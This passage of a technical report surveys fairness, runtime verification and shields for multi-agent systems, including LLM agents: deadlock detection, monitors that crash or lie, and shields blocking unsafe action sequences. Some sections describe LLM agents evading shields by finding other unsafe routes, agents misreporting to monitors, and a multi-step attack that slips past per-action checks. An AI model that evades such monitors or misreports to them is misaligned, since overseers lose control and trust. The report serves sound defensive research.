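1. One task of agent 1 uses 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so its dominant resource is memory. One task of agent 2 uses 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so its dominant resource is processors.
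2. If agent 1 runs y tasks and agent 2 runs z, equal dominant shares mean that 2y/9 = z/3.
3. The supply requires that y + 3z ≤ 9 and 4y + z ≤ 18.
4. The largest solution is y = 3 and z = 2. Agent 1 gets 3 processors and 12 gigabytes, agent 2 gets 6 processors and 2 gigabytes, and each has two thirds of its dominant resource.

Splitting each resource in half would have allowed agent 1 only 2.25 tasks and agent 2 only 1.5. The rule guarantees that no agent does worse than under an equal split, that no agent would rather have another's allocation, and that no agent can do better without another doing worse. It is also strategyproof, meaning that no agent can gain by misreporting its needs, whatever the others report.

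Agent 1 gets enough resources for 3 tasks if it reports its needs honestly. If it claims to need 2 processors per task instead of 1, the rule gives it 4.5 processors and 9 gigabytes, which is enough for only 2.25 tasks. If it claims to need 3 gigabytes per task instead of 4, it gets enough for only 2.7 tasks.

Some reasonable rules lack this property. One maximises the product of the two agents' task counts, which gives agent 1 about 4.1 tasks and agent 2 about 1.6. If agent 2 then claims to need 2 gigabytes per task instead of 1, its allocation rises to 1.8 tasks. Under dominant resource fairness, the same lie leaves its allocation unchanged at 2 tasks.

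The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- Each agent needs its resources in fixed proportions. A program that can save memory by computing more doesn't fit.
- Tasks are divisible. If half a task is worthless, Parkes and colleagues prove that no rule can be strategyproof, leave nothing to improve and also guarantee everyone at least the value of an equal split. Their own rule for this case gives up strategyproofness.
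- Each agent has one account. If agent 1 registers twice in the example, its two accounts together get about 4.2 tasks instead of 3, and agent 2 drops to 1.4, which is less than half the supply would have given it.
- Somebody controls all the resources and can enforce the division.

Fairness can also reduce the total value that the agents get, to as little as roughly 1/m of the maximum when there are m resources. Parkes and colleagues show that this worst case is unavoidable for any rule that is strategyproof, envy-free or at least as good as an equal split for every agent.

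The assumption about accounts is probably the easiest to break when agents come from separate makers. A company can start a hundred copies of an agent, and one agent can flood a queue with jobs, so the server has to divide resources among companies instead of accounts.

### Fifty years of strangers sharing the internet

The internet is a long-running case of separately designed agents sharing a resource without a central allocator. Each sender runs a congestion control algorithm, which decides how fast to send data without knowing how many others use the same link. If the senders together send more than the link can carry, packets of data are delayed in a queue, and when the queue is full, the link drops packets. Each sender has to work out its fair rate from these delays and losses.

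Reno and Cubic, two older algorithms, speed up until packets are lost and then slow down. Newer ones, including Copa, PCC and Google's BBR, try to keep the queue short. Each design may share a link well with copies of itself but badly with the others. Researchers have seen a single BBR sender take 35 to 40 per cent of a link it shared with 16 Cubic senders, when an equal share would have been about 6 per cent.

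*Prudentia* (Philip, Athapathu and colleagues, 2024) measured live internet services instead of isolated algorithms. It found that one popular file distribution service left competing applications with as little as 16 per cent of their max-min fair share.

Jain's index is a poor guide to such contests because it doesn't show who loses. In *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three BBR senders against one Cubic sender on two links. The index was 0.8 both times, but Cubic dominated on one link and BBR on the other. The paper proposes a measure called relative harm, which is the fraction of its speed that a sender loses when newcomers arrive, minus the fraction it would lose under equal sharing. If one newcomer joins two senders, each should lose a third of its speed. If they lose half, the relative harm is 1/2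 − 1/3, or about 0.17. A negative value means the newcomer is getting less than its share.

On a slow link with five Cubic senders and one BBR sender, the harm to Cubic was 0.68 with BBR's first version and 0.09 with its third. But harm stayed about the same on fast links with long delays, and in one test with short bursts of BBR traffic, Cubic took about as long to recover from the third version as from the first. Google released the first version in 2016, and by 2025 all its sites used the third. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, still requires better coexistence with Cubic before it will standardise BBR. Robotaxis will probably also be deployed years before there is an agreed standard.

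### Starvation among identical senders

Even if every sender installs the same algorithm, the shares can be extremely unequal. Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan (2022), in *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control*, proved this for algorithms with three properties:

- They are deterministic.
- They are efficient, in the weak sense that a sender alone on a link uses at least some fixed fraction of it, which may be as low as 1 per cent.
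- They are delay-convergent, meaning that on a steady link the delay settles into a small range.

"Starvation" here means that the ratio between the two senders' speeds has no finite upper bound. A permanent ratio of a million to one is therefore not starvation. A sender can starve without ever stopping completely if its share keeps shrinking toward zero.

The cause is jitter, which is delay unrelated to the queue. Wi-Fi equipment, for example, often holds acknowledgements back and sends them in batches. Suppose an older algorithm called Vegas tries to keep four packets of 1,500 bytes in the queue. These packets cause a delay of 0.5 milliseconds at 96 megabits per second and 0.05 milliseconds at 960 megabits per second. An error of 0.45 milliseconds can therefore change the sender's speed tenfold, and jitter on Wi-Fi can reach tens of milliseconds.

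The proof turns this into a general argument:

1. Choose a ratio, say 1,000, and list link speeds that each exceed the one before by more than that factor. The list is infinite, but the delays that the algorithm settles at all lie in one limited range.
2. So two speeds on the list must produce almost the same delay. Call them slow and fast.
3. Put two senders on one link whose capacity is the sum of these two speeds. Add a little jitter to each path, so that one sender observes exactly the delays of the slow link and the other those of the fast link.
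4. The algorithm is deterministic, so each sender behaves as it would on its own link, and the imbalance never corrects itself.

This works whenever the jitter can be more than twice as large as the range in which the delay settles, so algorithms that hold the delay very steady are the most vulnerable.

Arun and colleagues then produced large imbalances with real implementations on an emulated link of 120 megabits per second.

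| Algorithm | Difference between the two senders | Slower sender (Mbit/s) | Faster sender (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBR | Round trips of 40 and 80 milliseconds | 8.3 | 107 |
| Copa | One packet arrived 1 millisecond early | 8.8 | 95 |
| PCC Vivace | One sender got acknowledgements only every 60 milliseconds | 9.9 | 99.4 |
| PCC Allegro | One sender lost 2 per cent of its packets at random | 10.3 | 99.1 |

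Jain's index for the Copa run is 0.59, and the lowest possible value for two senders is 0.5. These runs can't show that the ratio has no limit, and the theorem doesn't strictly cover BBR and PCC because they use some randomness. But the runs show that the mechanism works on ordinary equipment. PCC Allegro shared the link evenly when both senders lost 2 per cent of their packets, so the uneven sharing came from the difference between the two paths.

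#### Ways out

Arun and colleagues suggest several ways around the problem. An algorithm can let the delay swing by at least half the expected jitter, so that it keeps getting new information. It can limit itself to a known range of speeds and spread them over clearly different delays. With 10 milliseconds of jitter and a maximum delay of 100, this allows speeds to differ by a factor of about a thousand while keeping the imbalance below two to one. Routers can also mark packets when a queue builds up, a signal that jitter can't produce.

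Reno and Cubic aren't delay-convergent. In simulations with uneven acknowledgements, Arun and colleagues found ratios of only 2.7 and 3.2, and argued that the imbalance stays bounded. Later tests in *FRCC* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026) cast doubt on this, because the imbalance under both algorithms grew with link speed when acknowledgements were batched.

FRCC also introduces an algorithm of the same name, the first that limits delay and has a proven bound on unfairness under jitter. Its senders use delay to signal what fraction of the link each should take, rather than what speed. If FRCC is set up for 10 milliseconds of jitter, a queueing delay of 30 milliseconds means each sender should take a third. A sender that misjudges this delay by up to 10 milliseconds will aim for between a quarter and a half, however fast the link is. To estimate the link's capacity, and so the fraction it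 already uses, each sender briefly sends extra data and measures how much the delay grows.

With FRCC, one sender provably gets at most 6.6 times the speed of the other, or about 13 times if jitter doubles the round trip for only one of them. The proof covers two senders with equal propagation delays whose measurements never collide. In tests, the shares became roughly equal even with 128 milliseconds of jitter, but this took tens of seconds. The main limitation for separate makers is that every sender has to run FRCC, since Agarwal and colleagues left coexistence with other algorithms for future work.

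Senders that never communicate can share fairly only if they read the same signal in the same way. *Contracts* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, 2026), another paper by the same three researchers, calls this implicit agreement a contract, although nobody publishes it or promises anything. The paper shows that many such agreements lead to starvation, and that the choice of agreement determines how a design trades fairness against robustness, delay and the range of speeds it supports.

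The alternative is to let the network divide the link. With fair queuing, a router keeps a separate queue for each flow of data and serves the queues in turn, so a sender that floods the link mainly delays its own packets. Much like the lock server, this needs no access to anyone's algorithm. *Principles for Internet Congestion Management* (2024) proposes a framework that fits the internet's commercial arrangements and whose allocations don't depend on the senders' algorithms. However, routers are expensive to change. Arun (2022), in *Congestion control algorithms are not fair*, hopes that an algorithm outside the theorem's scope might make fair queuing unnecessary, at least where no sender is malicious. Competing makers can't safely assume that no sender is malicious, so for them I would prioritize enforcement in the network.

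### Who gets the airspace

Drone operators do exchange their plans, so they don't have to guess one another's needs from delays. But the rule for resolving conflicts can favour some operators over others. Evans, Egorov and Munn simulated the rule "first requested, first served" for two competing operators in *Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM*. Under this rule, the operator that files later has to delay its departure until the conflict is gone.

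In one scenario, two parcel companies served the same area from warehouses 12 kilometres apart. In the other, two air taxi companies shared seven landing sites. Operator 2 always filed at the moment it wanted to depart, while operator 1 filed up to 30 minutes earlier. Each operator had between 25 and 250 flights an hour.

The operator that files later has longer delays. When each operator had 250 parcel flights an hour and operator 1 filed 30 minutes ahead, the average delay was just over half an hour for operator 1 and more than an hour and 45 minutes for operator 2. For air taxis, it was about one minute for operator 1 and more than 20 minutes for operator 2. At 25 flights an hour, average delays were nine seconds or less in both scenarios. In light traffic, filing seven and a half minutes ahead let the parcel company fly almost as if it had no competitor.

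Filing early isn't a sign of greater need. An inspection company can plan its flights days ahead, but an air taxi or an urgent medical delivery can't. Airbus' *Open Skies For All* also warns that operators might reserve more airspace than they need to keep competitors out, or file false plans.

Evans and colleagues measured fairness by converting each operator's average delay into a penalty and dividing the geometric mean of the penalties by their arithmetic mean. Equal penalties give 1, and penalties of 1 and 4 give 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. Because short delays hardly bother anyone, the penalty grows with the square root of the delay up to one minute, in proportion to the delay from one to five minutes, and with its square after that. In the busiest traffic, fairness fell below 0.6 for parcels and below 0.2 for air taxis.

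These scores depend heavily on the cost formula. If cost equals delay, the parcel scenario with a 30-minute head start scores 0.85 in the busiest traffic, where delays are nearly two hours, and 0.35 in the lightest, where they are a few seconds. The index then makes the lightest traffic look much less fair, so the delays themselves are better evidence than the index.

The study varied only the head start and the amount of traffic, and didn't simulate any other allocation rule. Evans and colleagues discuss auctions, which could shut out every operator but the winner, and points systems like those for organ transplants. They recommend a freeze horizon, a fixed time before departure. All plans would have equal priority until then, and afterwards they would be protected from later plans. The results suggest that a horizon of 250 seconds would keep fairness at 0.95 or above, but someone would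 still have to decide who gives way before the horizon.

They also describe how American aviation once dealt with misreporting. The FAA used to assign landing slots by estimated arrival time, and airlines stopped reporting delays and cancellations because they could lose their slots by doing so. The agency removed this incentive by letting airlines keep those slots and use them for other flights. A similar rule for drones would encourage operators to report cancellations, though it might also reward them for filing flights they never meant to fly.

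### Shields that enforce fairness

A shield can enforce a fair division directly if all decisions pass through it. *Fairness Shields* (2024) builds shields for programs that make decisions about people from different groups. The shield monitors the decisions and changes some so that the measured bias between the groups stays within a chosen threshold, at the lowest expected cost. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, calls these shields the first method of intervening at runtime to keep deployed decision-makers fair.

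The guarantee depends on the time window. One type of shield ensures fairness in every run of a fixed number of decisions. Three others cover a series of periods. Two reuse a precomputed shield in each period, and the third computes a new one at the start of each period. These three guarantee fairness only if neither group is too rare in a period. This condition is hard to avoid, because if only one member of a group applies, the group's acceptance rate is either 0 or 100 per cent.

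In tests on classifiers trained on well-known datasets, the shielded classifiers were fair in every fixed-length run and in most runs with repeated periods. The loss of usefulness was usually small. It was larger with stricter thresholds and smaller for classifiers whose training had already made them fairer.

Neither work tested agents that compete for a resource. A drone authorisation service could probably use the same idea by treating operators as the groups and approved flights as the favourable decisions. An operator with only two requests in an hour would be a rare group, so the service might need to balance its decisions over a day. An operator can still wait a very long time at noon even if its total for the day is fair.

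## Monitoring and correcting agents while they run

A fairness shield acts on decisions as a system makes them. Monitors and shields can also cover other collective properties. They suit agents with private policies because they need only observable events, such as a lock request, a message or a car's position. Ferrando (2025) similarly argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that a monitor can check whether a large language model's outputs keep to safety rules, even though nobody can verify the model's internal reasoning.

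### From a formula to three verdicts

Suppose robot B must stay out of a loading bay until robot A has left. As a formula this is (¬b) U a, where b means "B is in the bay", a means "A has left" and U means "until". A monitor can check it by rewriting the formula after each observation. The formula holds if either A has left now, or B is outside now and the same formula holds from the next moment on. The monitor fills in what it has just observed into this condition and keeps whatever remains to be checked.

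| Observation | What remains to be checked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A inside, B outside | (¬b) U a | Not yet known |
| A inside, B outside | (¬b) U a | Not yet known |
| A has left, B outside | Nothing | Satisfied |

If B had entered at the third step with A still inside, the verdict would have been "violated". If A never leaves and B keeps waiting, the verdict stays "not yet known" forever, even though the formula is then false.

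Amjad and colleagues proved that this rewriting finds every verdict a trace supports, provided the monitor detects when the remaining formula is always true or always false, which can be hard. For example, "A leaves at some point, or A is inside at some point" is true of every trace, but neither half has a verdict at the start, so a monitor that checks the halves separately misses the verdict for the whole formula.

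*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes a way to do this work in advance. The method builds one automaton for the formula and one for its negation, and runs both on the trace. The verdict is "satisfied" once the trace can no longer satisfy the negation, and "violated" once it can no longer satisfy the formula. Processing each event then takes only a table lookup, though the table can get very large.

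### Which properties can get a verdict

Researchers disagree about what makes a property monitorable. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) reviews several definitions, one of which admits only safety properties. Under a broader one, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, a property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still produce a verdict. Amjad and colleagues show that every safety property meets this definition. So does every property that a finite trace can confirm whenever it is true, such as "this car eventually gets through".

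"Every request is eventually granted" is not monitorable because, as explained earlier, it never gets a verdict. "Agent 2 works at least five times" is monitorable, and so is the same statement with any other number. But freedom from starvation requires agent 2 to keep working, so the statement must hold for every number, and that combined requirement is not monitorable.

The property "Every request is granted within 30 seconds" is monitorable, using a timer for each request. Suppose agent 2 asks for a resource at second 0 and agent 3 asks for one at second 12. Agent 3 gets its resource at second 20, which stops its timer. If agent 2 is still waiting when second 30 passes, the verdict is "violated". The monitor can't reach "satisfied" while new requests may still arrive. It also needs its own clock, because agents that are stuck may not produce any events to trigger a check.

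A weaker definition requires only that at least one finite trace lead to a verdict. The property "Either a backup system starts at the second step, or agent 2 works again and again" meets this definition. But if the backup doesn't start at the second step, no verdict is possible after that, so the operator gains nothing by keeping the monitor on.

### Finding a deadlock

A missed deadline shows that agent 2 has waited too long, but not why. A wait-for graph can show whether the cause is a deadlock. It has a point for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to each agent that holds something it is waiting for. If no agent can proceed until it gets everything it is waiting for, there is a deadlock exactly when the arrows form a cycle. In the frozen ring 11111, they form the cycle 0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 0.

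A lock server can build this graph without asking the agents anything, since it knows who holds each resource and who has asked for it. A new cycle can appear only when somebody starts waiting, so the server can search at that moment, following the arrows from the new waiter to see if they lead back. (If an agent needs only one of several charging bays, a cycle is not enough, because a bay outside the cycle may become free.)

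An observer that gathers reports from several servers can find cycles of waiting that never existed. Suppose agent 1 is waiting for a file that agent 2 holds. Agent 2 returns the file and then asks for a charging bay that agent 1 holds. If the report about the bay arrives before the report about the file, the two agents will appear to be waiting for each other.

In 1983, K. Mani Chandy, Jayadev Misra and Laura Haas published an algorithm that needs no central observer. The agents pass short messages, called probes, along the arrows:

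1. An agent that has waited for some time sends a probe with its own number to the agent that holds what it wants.
2. An agent that isn't waiting discards any probe it receives.
3. A waiting agent passes the probe on to the agent it is waiting for, but only once for each starting agent.
4. An agent that gets its own probe back is part of a deadlock.

In 11111, agent 0's probe passes through agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 and returns to agent 0 after five messages. If agent 3 had both its resources and was working, it would correctly discard the probe, because agent 2 would get its turn when agent 3 finished. The result is reliable if messages between two agents arrive in order and a waiting agent keeps waiting until it is served. An agent that stops waiting without telling the others can break the cycle while the probe is still travelling, which causes a false alarm.

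The agents also have to agree on what to do about a deadlock. If all five send probes, all five detect the deadlock. If they all then put their resources back, they may end up in the livelock described at the start. One remedy is for each probe to record the highest agent number it finds as it goes round. The highest number is always 4, so agent 4 puts back resource 4, and agent 3 takes it and works.

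#### When agents misreport what they wait for

The probe algorithm works only if every agent handles probes correctly. If agent 3 is waiting but discards probes as though it were not, no probe completes the cycle and the deadlock goes undetected. An agent can also claim to be waiting when it isn't. Suppose agent 2 is waiting for agent 3, which is working. If agent 3 sends agent 2's probe straight back, agent 2 wrongly concludes that it is deadlocked and may give up a resource that agent 3 wants.

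For locks, the remedy is to get the information from the server instead of the agents. Waits for messages are harder, since often only the agent has information about what it is waiting for. A2A's "working" state, for example, doesn't show whom an agent is waiting for, so probes between A2A agents would need an extension, which would have to rely on what each agent reports. Without an independent record, a deadline is safer because it depends only on whether the work got done.

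### Monitors that each see only part

Often no single observer sees every event. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, study a central verifier that depends on agents' reports, some of which may get lost or blocked. They want the verifier to be sound (it never wrongly reports a violation or wrongly reports that there was none), decisive (it never answers "unknown") and available (it always answers by its deadline). They prove that no verifier can be all three if the property being checked depends on events at two or more agents.

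The proof compares two runs. Suppose a fleet may use 10 units of radio emissions in total. Agent 1 reports 6, and nothing arrives from agent 2. In one run, agent 2 used 5 units and somebody jammed its report. In the other, it used none and had nothing to report. The verifier has the same information in both runs, so any definite answer is wrong in one of them. The verifier therefore has to be allowed to answer "unknown".

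To reduce "unknown" verdicts, Kekatos and colleagues have each agent number its events and regularly send a short summary with its latest number and the time. The verifier can then detect lost reports from gaps in the numbers and silent agents from missing summaries. It limits its verdict to the period that every agent's summaries cover, as in "no violation up to 12:04".

The new protocol was tested on a simulated surveillance swarm of four robots with an LLM as planner. In nine incidents that no robot could have recognised alone, separate checks on each robot gave a false all-clear every time, an ordinary central monitor did so three times, and the new protocol never did. However, the protocol could not always reach a verdict, and in one set of tests 26 of 69 checks ended in "unknown". Leaving out the summaries would reduce traffic by less than 7 per cent, but it led to 25 false all-clears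 in 72 checks.

Agents that leave the group cause a similar problem, because the verifier can't tell a robot that has left from one that somebody has silenced. When the verifier assumed that silent robots had left, it gave 24 false all-clears. When it assumed they were still there, it left unresolved 27 checks that it could have settled. Both problems disappeared when robots reported joining and leaving in the same numbered stream as other events. A street monitor would need something similar for cars that turn off the street.

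All of this assumes that the agents report honestly. If an agent leaves out some of its own events, only an independent witness can expose the omission.

#### Monitors that crash, lie or disagree

The monitors can also fail. In *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026) ask how many monitors must see each event for every non-faulty monitor to reconstruct the whole run when up to t monitors are faulty. If faulty monitors can only crash, t + 1 is enough, because at least one monitor that saw the event will keep running. If they can send false reports, it takes 2t + 1. All t faulty monitors can report an event that never happened, so an event counts only if at least t + 1 monitors report it. With 2t + 1 observers, a real event still gets t + 1 reports if all the faulty monitors stay silent.

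So if one of three companies might lie, all three have to see every event. Anyone relying on the result should also wait until two monitors give the same verdict. The theorem assumes that the original observations are genuine, for example because the observed system signs them.

*Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Castañeda and Rodríguez, 2025) proves that when monitors may crash and communication delays have no bound, the monitors can decide only properties that don't depend on the real-time order of events at different agents. If a different monitor watches each robot, for example, the monitors can't decide whether robot B entered the bay before or after robot A left. Allowing more than three verdicts doesn't help. Timestamps from the observed system help with many such properties, but the monitors may then raise an alarm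 about a correct run if they can show that the same system could produce an incorrect one.

Agents' clocks are never perfectly synchronised. If two cars report being in a junction 50 milliseconds apart and their clocks may differ by 100 milliseconds, a monitor can't tell from the reports whether they were there at the same time. The number of possible orders of events grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (2017) shows that no monitor can be accurate, fast and non-intrusive for every condition unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The hard cases arise only when every agent changes state within the margin of clock error, so closely synchronised clocks probably prevent most of them.

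Practical designs often assume that these difficulties don't arise. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (2023), for example, lets each monitor see only some of the events, but assumes that no monitor fails, no message gets lost and the clocks differ by at most a known amount. These assumptions are reasonable inside one company's data centre but much less so for cars from three companies.

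### Blocking actions before they do harm

A shield can enforce a safety property by blocking actions, but it has to act early enough. Blocking a car's accelerator a metre before a wall doesn't prevent the crash. The usual method therefore works backwards, much like the strategy search for ATL:

1. Mark every state that violates the property.
2. Mark every state from which the shielded agents can't avoid a marked state, whatever the others do.
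3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to mark.
4. While the system runs, block every action that could lead to a marked state.

In the left-first ring, the only state to mark is 11111. If the agents move one at a time, the shield has to intervene in five states, such as 11110. In that state, agent 4 could take resource 4, which would lead to 11111, or agent 3 could take the same resource and start to work. The shield blocks agent 4 but allows agent 3 to move. The other 81 states remain reachable, and at least one agent can move in each of them.

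Blocking can't enforce liveness, since it can't make an agent do anything. If agent 3 keeps both its resources forever, there is no action to block. Something has to take the resources back, as a lock server does after a deadline.

#### One shield for each agent

The shield for the ring must monitor all five agents and be able to stop any of them, but separate makers would probably prefer a shield inside each agent. Suppose all five agents start at the same moment, and each may take its left resource or wait. Of the 32 combinations, 31 are safe, and a central shield can allow all 31. Five separate shields that can't communicate have to fix in advance what each agent may do, so that every combination of permitted actions is safe.

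*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that starts from one safe combination and gives the agents further options one at a time, as long as every resulting combination is safe. If every agent is waiting at the start, the method lets agents 0 to 3 take their resource but requires agent 4 to wait. This allows 16 combinations but rules out some safe ones, such as agent 4 taking its resource while agent 0 waits.

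A shield that assumes nothing about the other agents often can't be built, according to *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024). In a row of cars, each car's shield would have to allow for anything the car ahead might do. The paper therefore uses an assume-guarantee chain, in which the shield of the car ahead guarantees that it won't behave dangerously and the next car's shield relies on that guarantee. Somebody has to supply these guarantees by hand. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead searches for a set of duties, one per agent, that together imply the collective property.

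This fits well with the contracts between makers described earlier. If every action has to pass through the shield, an inspector can check the shield, which may be small, and ignore the neural network behind it.

#### Shields that cause deadlock

Suppose each of the two delivery robots has a shield that stops it from entering the bay while the other robot is within 5 metres of the entrance. The robots will never meet inside the bay, but if they arrive together, each shield blocks its robot until the other moves away, and neither ever enters. The shields cause this deadlock, not the robots' policies. The robots that froze under control barrier functions had the same problem.

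The remedy is to count any state in which the shields leave no agent a useful move as a violation, and to rerun the backward search. The search has to cover both shields together, because each will pass if its maker tests it alone.

### Monitors and shields for LLM agents

With LLM agents, harm often comes from a series of actions that each look harmless. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, October 2026) presents a shield against this. In its example, an agent requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds a mention of ammunition to a free-text field in the cargo list, and then sends the aircraft across. Only the whole series breaks the rules. The shield tries each action on a copy of its model of the world and carries it out for real only if the rules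 on place, time and content still hold.

In simulations, no attack succeeded against the full shield, and it produced no observed false alarms. A planner that didn't know the rules broke them in most missions without the shield and in none with it. Four out of five missions in which the shield refused an action still ended acceptably.

Other results are much less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a shield blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues note that this finding comes from a single study, and they give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty. It's therefore hard to say which result is more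 typical, but the number of blocked actions is a poor measure of whether a shield works.

#### Agents that act on outdated data

An LLM agent may spend seconds or minutes generating text between reading shared data and acting on it, and another agent can change the data in the meantime. In June 2026, Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, defined four faults that can result:

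- Stale generation: an agent reads a travel date of 14 June, somebody changes it to 21 June, and the agent books the 14th.
- Phantom tool: an agent plans to use a tool that somebody removes before the agent gets to it.
- Causal cascade: an agent's result rests on another agent's work that the system has since withdrawn.
- Tool-effect reordering: the system carries out an agent's actions in a different order from the one the agent intended.

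Khan's detector works from a log of what each agent read and wrote, and when. It reports stale generation if an agent reads a value and another agent writes a different one before the first agent writes. Machine-checked proofs show that the detector finds exactly the logs that match its formal definitions. For causal cascades, ordinary logs lack some of the necessary information, so the detector uses a broader definition that also catches harmless cases.

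Khan also compared two ways to prevent stale generation. With locking, an agent must lock the data before reading it, and the system drops the operation if the lock is already taken. With snapshot isolation, agents read freely, but the system rejects a write if the data has changed since the agent read it. The table shows how many of the 100 GPT-4o sessions for each combination contained stale generation.

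| Workflow | No protection | Locking | Snapshot isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor and reviewer share a document | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Planner writes a plan, then executor follows it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reporter, triager and engineer share a ticket | 33% | 0% | 3% |

The 3 per cent arose because snapshot isolation didn't check agents that only read. The zeros in the first row are misleading because both methods discarded the reviewer's update in every session. Nobody acted on outdated data, but the reviewer starved, in this report's sense of the term, so nobody got a review.

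Prevention otherwise added fairly little overhead. Snapshot isolation used about 8 per cent more tokens (the units of text an LLM processes) in one workflow, and added no measurable amount between sessions elsewhere. Locking raised costs by up to 1.6 times with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a further test with heavy competition for the same data, each rejected write led to about one repeated generation.

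How often stale generation occurs depends on whether agents share data that can change. Khan designed the workflows in the table to vary in this respect, so their rates don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. The detector found no stale generation in 600 public traces from existing multi-agent systems, but did in 90 of 100 sessions where a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace. A stale value also doesn't always change the decision. When Khan reran decisions with the current value, the reviewer reached a different conclusion in all 43 cases, the engineer in 18 of 33, and the editor in none of 100.

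None of the four faults is a deadlock, so a system whose locks make agents wait, instead of dropping their operations, still needs a wait-for graph.

#### Checking the messages in a negotiation

The message-checking layer that Albayaydh and Zhao published in August 2026 sits between two agents that negotiate over A2A. It checks each message against a format and a set of rules, such as that the turn number must rise by one and neither agent may move the deadline. If a message breaks a rule, the layer returns it to the sender. If a message is only suspicious, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the previous one, the layer delivers it with a flag.

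In the main test, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued A twice as highly as B, and the other valued B twice as highly as A. Their combined value reaches its maximum of 400 when each gets all of its preferred good. An even split gives 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum. Each condition had 30 trials.

| Model | Average share of the maximum, without and with checks | Standard deviation, without and with checks |
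|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% and 78.2% | 15.2 and 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.5% and 82.8% | 6.6 and 5.8 points |

The checks made the results more consistent but hardly better on average. This is roughly what we should expect, because negotiators can reach a poor deal using only valid messages. Every negotiation in the prescribed format ended in agreement, with or without the checks, so we should attribute the agreements to the format.

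The layer also can't detect when an agent in an auction bids something other than its true valuation, because that valuation never appears in a message. In one experiment, the auction's rules made it best for each agent to bid exactly what the item was worth to it. Llama 4 Scout did so in all 30 trials, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one. In a third task, three agents had to agree on who would do which of five jobs. They succeeded once in 24 attempts, and Albayaydh and Zhao never ran this task with the checks switched on. Both Llama models are small and dated, so stronger ones may well negotiate better, but their valuations would still be hidden from the layer.

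### Monitoring without seeing the data

Even observable events can be sensitive. A log of lock requests shows what a company's agents are working on, and the makers may not want a competitor or a regulator to read it. The regulator may also want to keep the property secret so that nobody tunes an agent to pass the check. Henzinger and Karimi offer a protocol for each case. In the first, both sides know the property and the monitor learns only the verdict. The second also hides the property from the observed system. *Monitoring in the Dark* (Koll, Hang and colleagues, 2025) does the same for measurements from machines such as drones.

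These protocols use heavy cryptography and are slow. *Sharing The Secret* speeds up monitoring by splitting the monitor across several computers. To share the number 100 among three computers, the system picks two random numbers between 0 and 255, then chooses the third so that the sum of all three leaves a remainder of 100 when divided by 256. Each computer gets one number, which reveals nothing on its own. The computers can add shared values and, with some extra messages, multiply and compare them, all without reconstructing them. After each step, they reveal only whether a violation has occurred.

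In one test close to the subject of this report, the monitor checked that nobody locked or unlocked the same lock twice in a row. Each step took 0.16 seconds for 100 locks and 1.27 seconds for 1,000, while the earlier method needed at least 18 seconds for comparable properties. This is fast enough for agents that take several seconds to choose each action, but too slow to prevent an imminent collision between cars.

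The privacy guarantee in these tests holds only if no two of the three computers pool their data. The protocol also assumes that everybody follows it, and it can't detect whether the system shared its true events or invented ones. An independent witness could check this, but some privacy would be lost because the witness sees the events. A lock server could fill this role with little loss of privacy, because it already tracks who holds which lock.

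### Who runs the monitor

If a shared resource has an owner, the owner is usually the best monitor. A file server receives every request, is neutral between the agents, and can respond to problems by refusing a request or taking back a lock. In drone traffic, each operator or its service provider checks whether its own drones keep to their plans and warns the others if they don't. This works only as long as operators report their own lapses.

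Nobody fills this role for robotaxis from three companies on one street. A city could put up cameras, which would show when cars have stopped making progress but not what each one is waiting for. The companies could instead run the monitor jointly, with one computer each. Rodríguez and colleagues' result implies that this setup would tolerate one dishonest company if all three observed every event, and that tolerating two would take five observers. A car around the corner can't detect the jam, so the companies would probably also have to share signed sensor data or rely on the city's cameras.

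Whoever runs the monitor also needs the authority to act on its results. In the ring, agent 4 puts its resource back because all five agents follow a rule that picks the highest number. For three cars nose to nose, the companies or the city would have to decide in advance whose car reverses.

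## How LLM agents coordinate in experiments

Most of what we know about groups of LLM agents comes from experiments that put them together and count what happens. Nearly all of these experiments use copies of one model. The agents are therefore more like the three Waymos in San Francisco than the three brands in Austin, and the results are weaker evidence about agents from separate makers.

### Five copies around the table

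*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) puts LLMs in the ring of five philosophers. At each step, an agent learns who holds the forks on its left and right. It then reaches for one, puts down whatever it holds, or waits. If it has both forks at the end of the step, it eats and the forks go back on the table. A run lasts at most 30 steps. The prompt includes the rules, a warning about deadlock and a request to avoid it, but no method for doing so.

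Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested five models, along with agents that picked actions at random, in 20 or 30 runs per condition. Each run had five agents, which either chose their actions simultaneously or acted one at a time, so that each could see what the one before had done.

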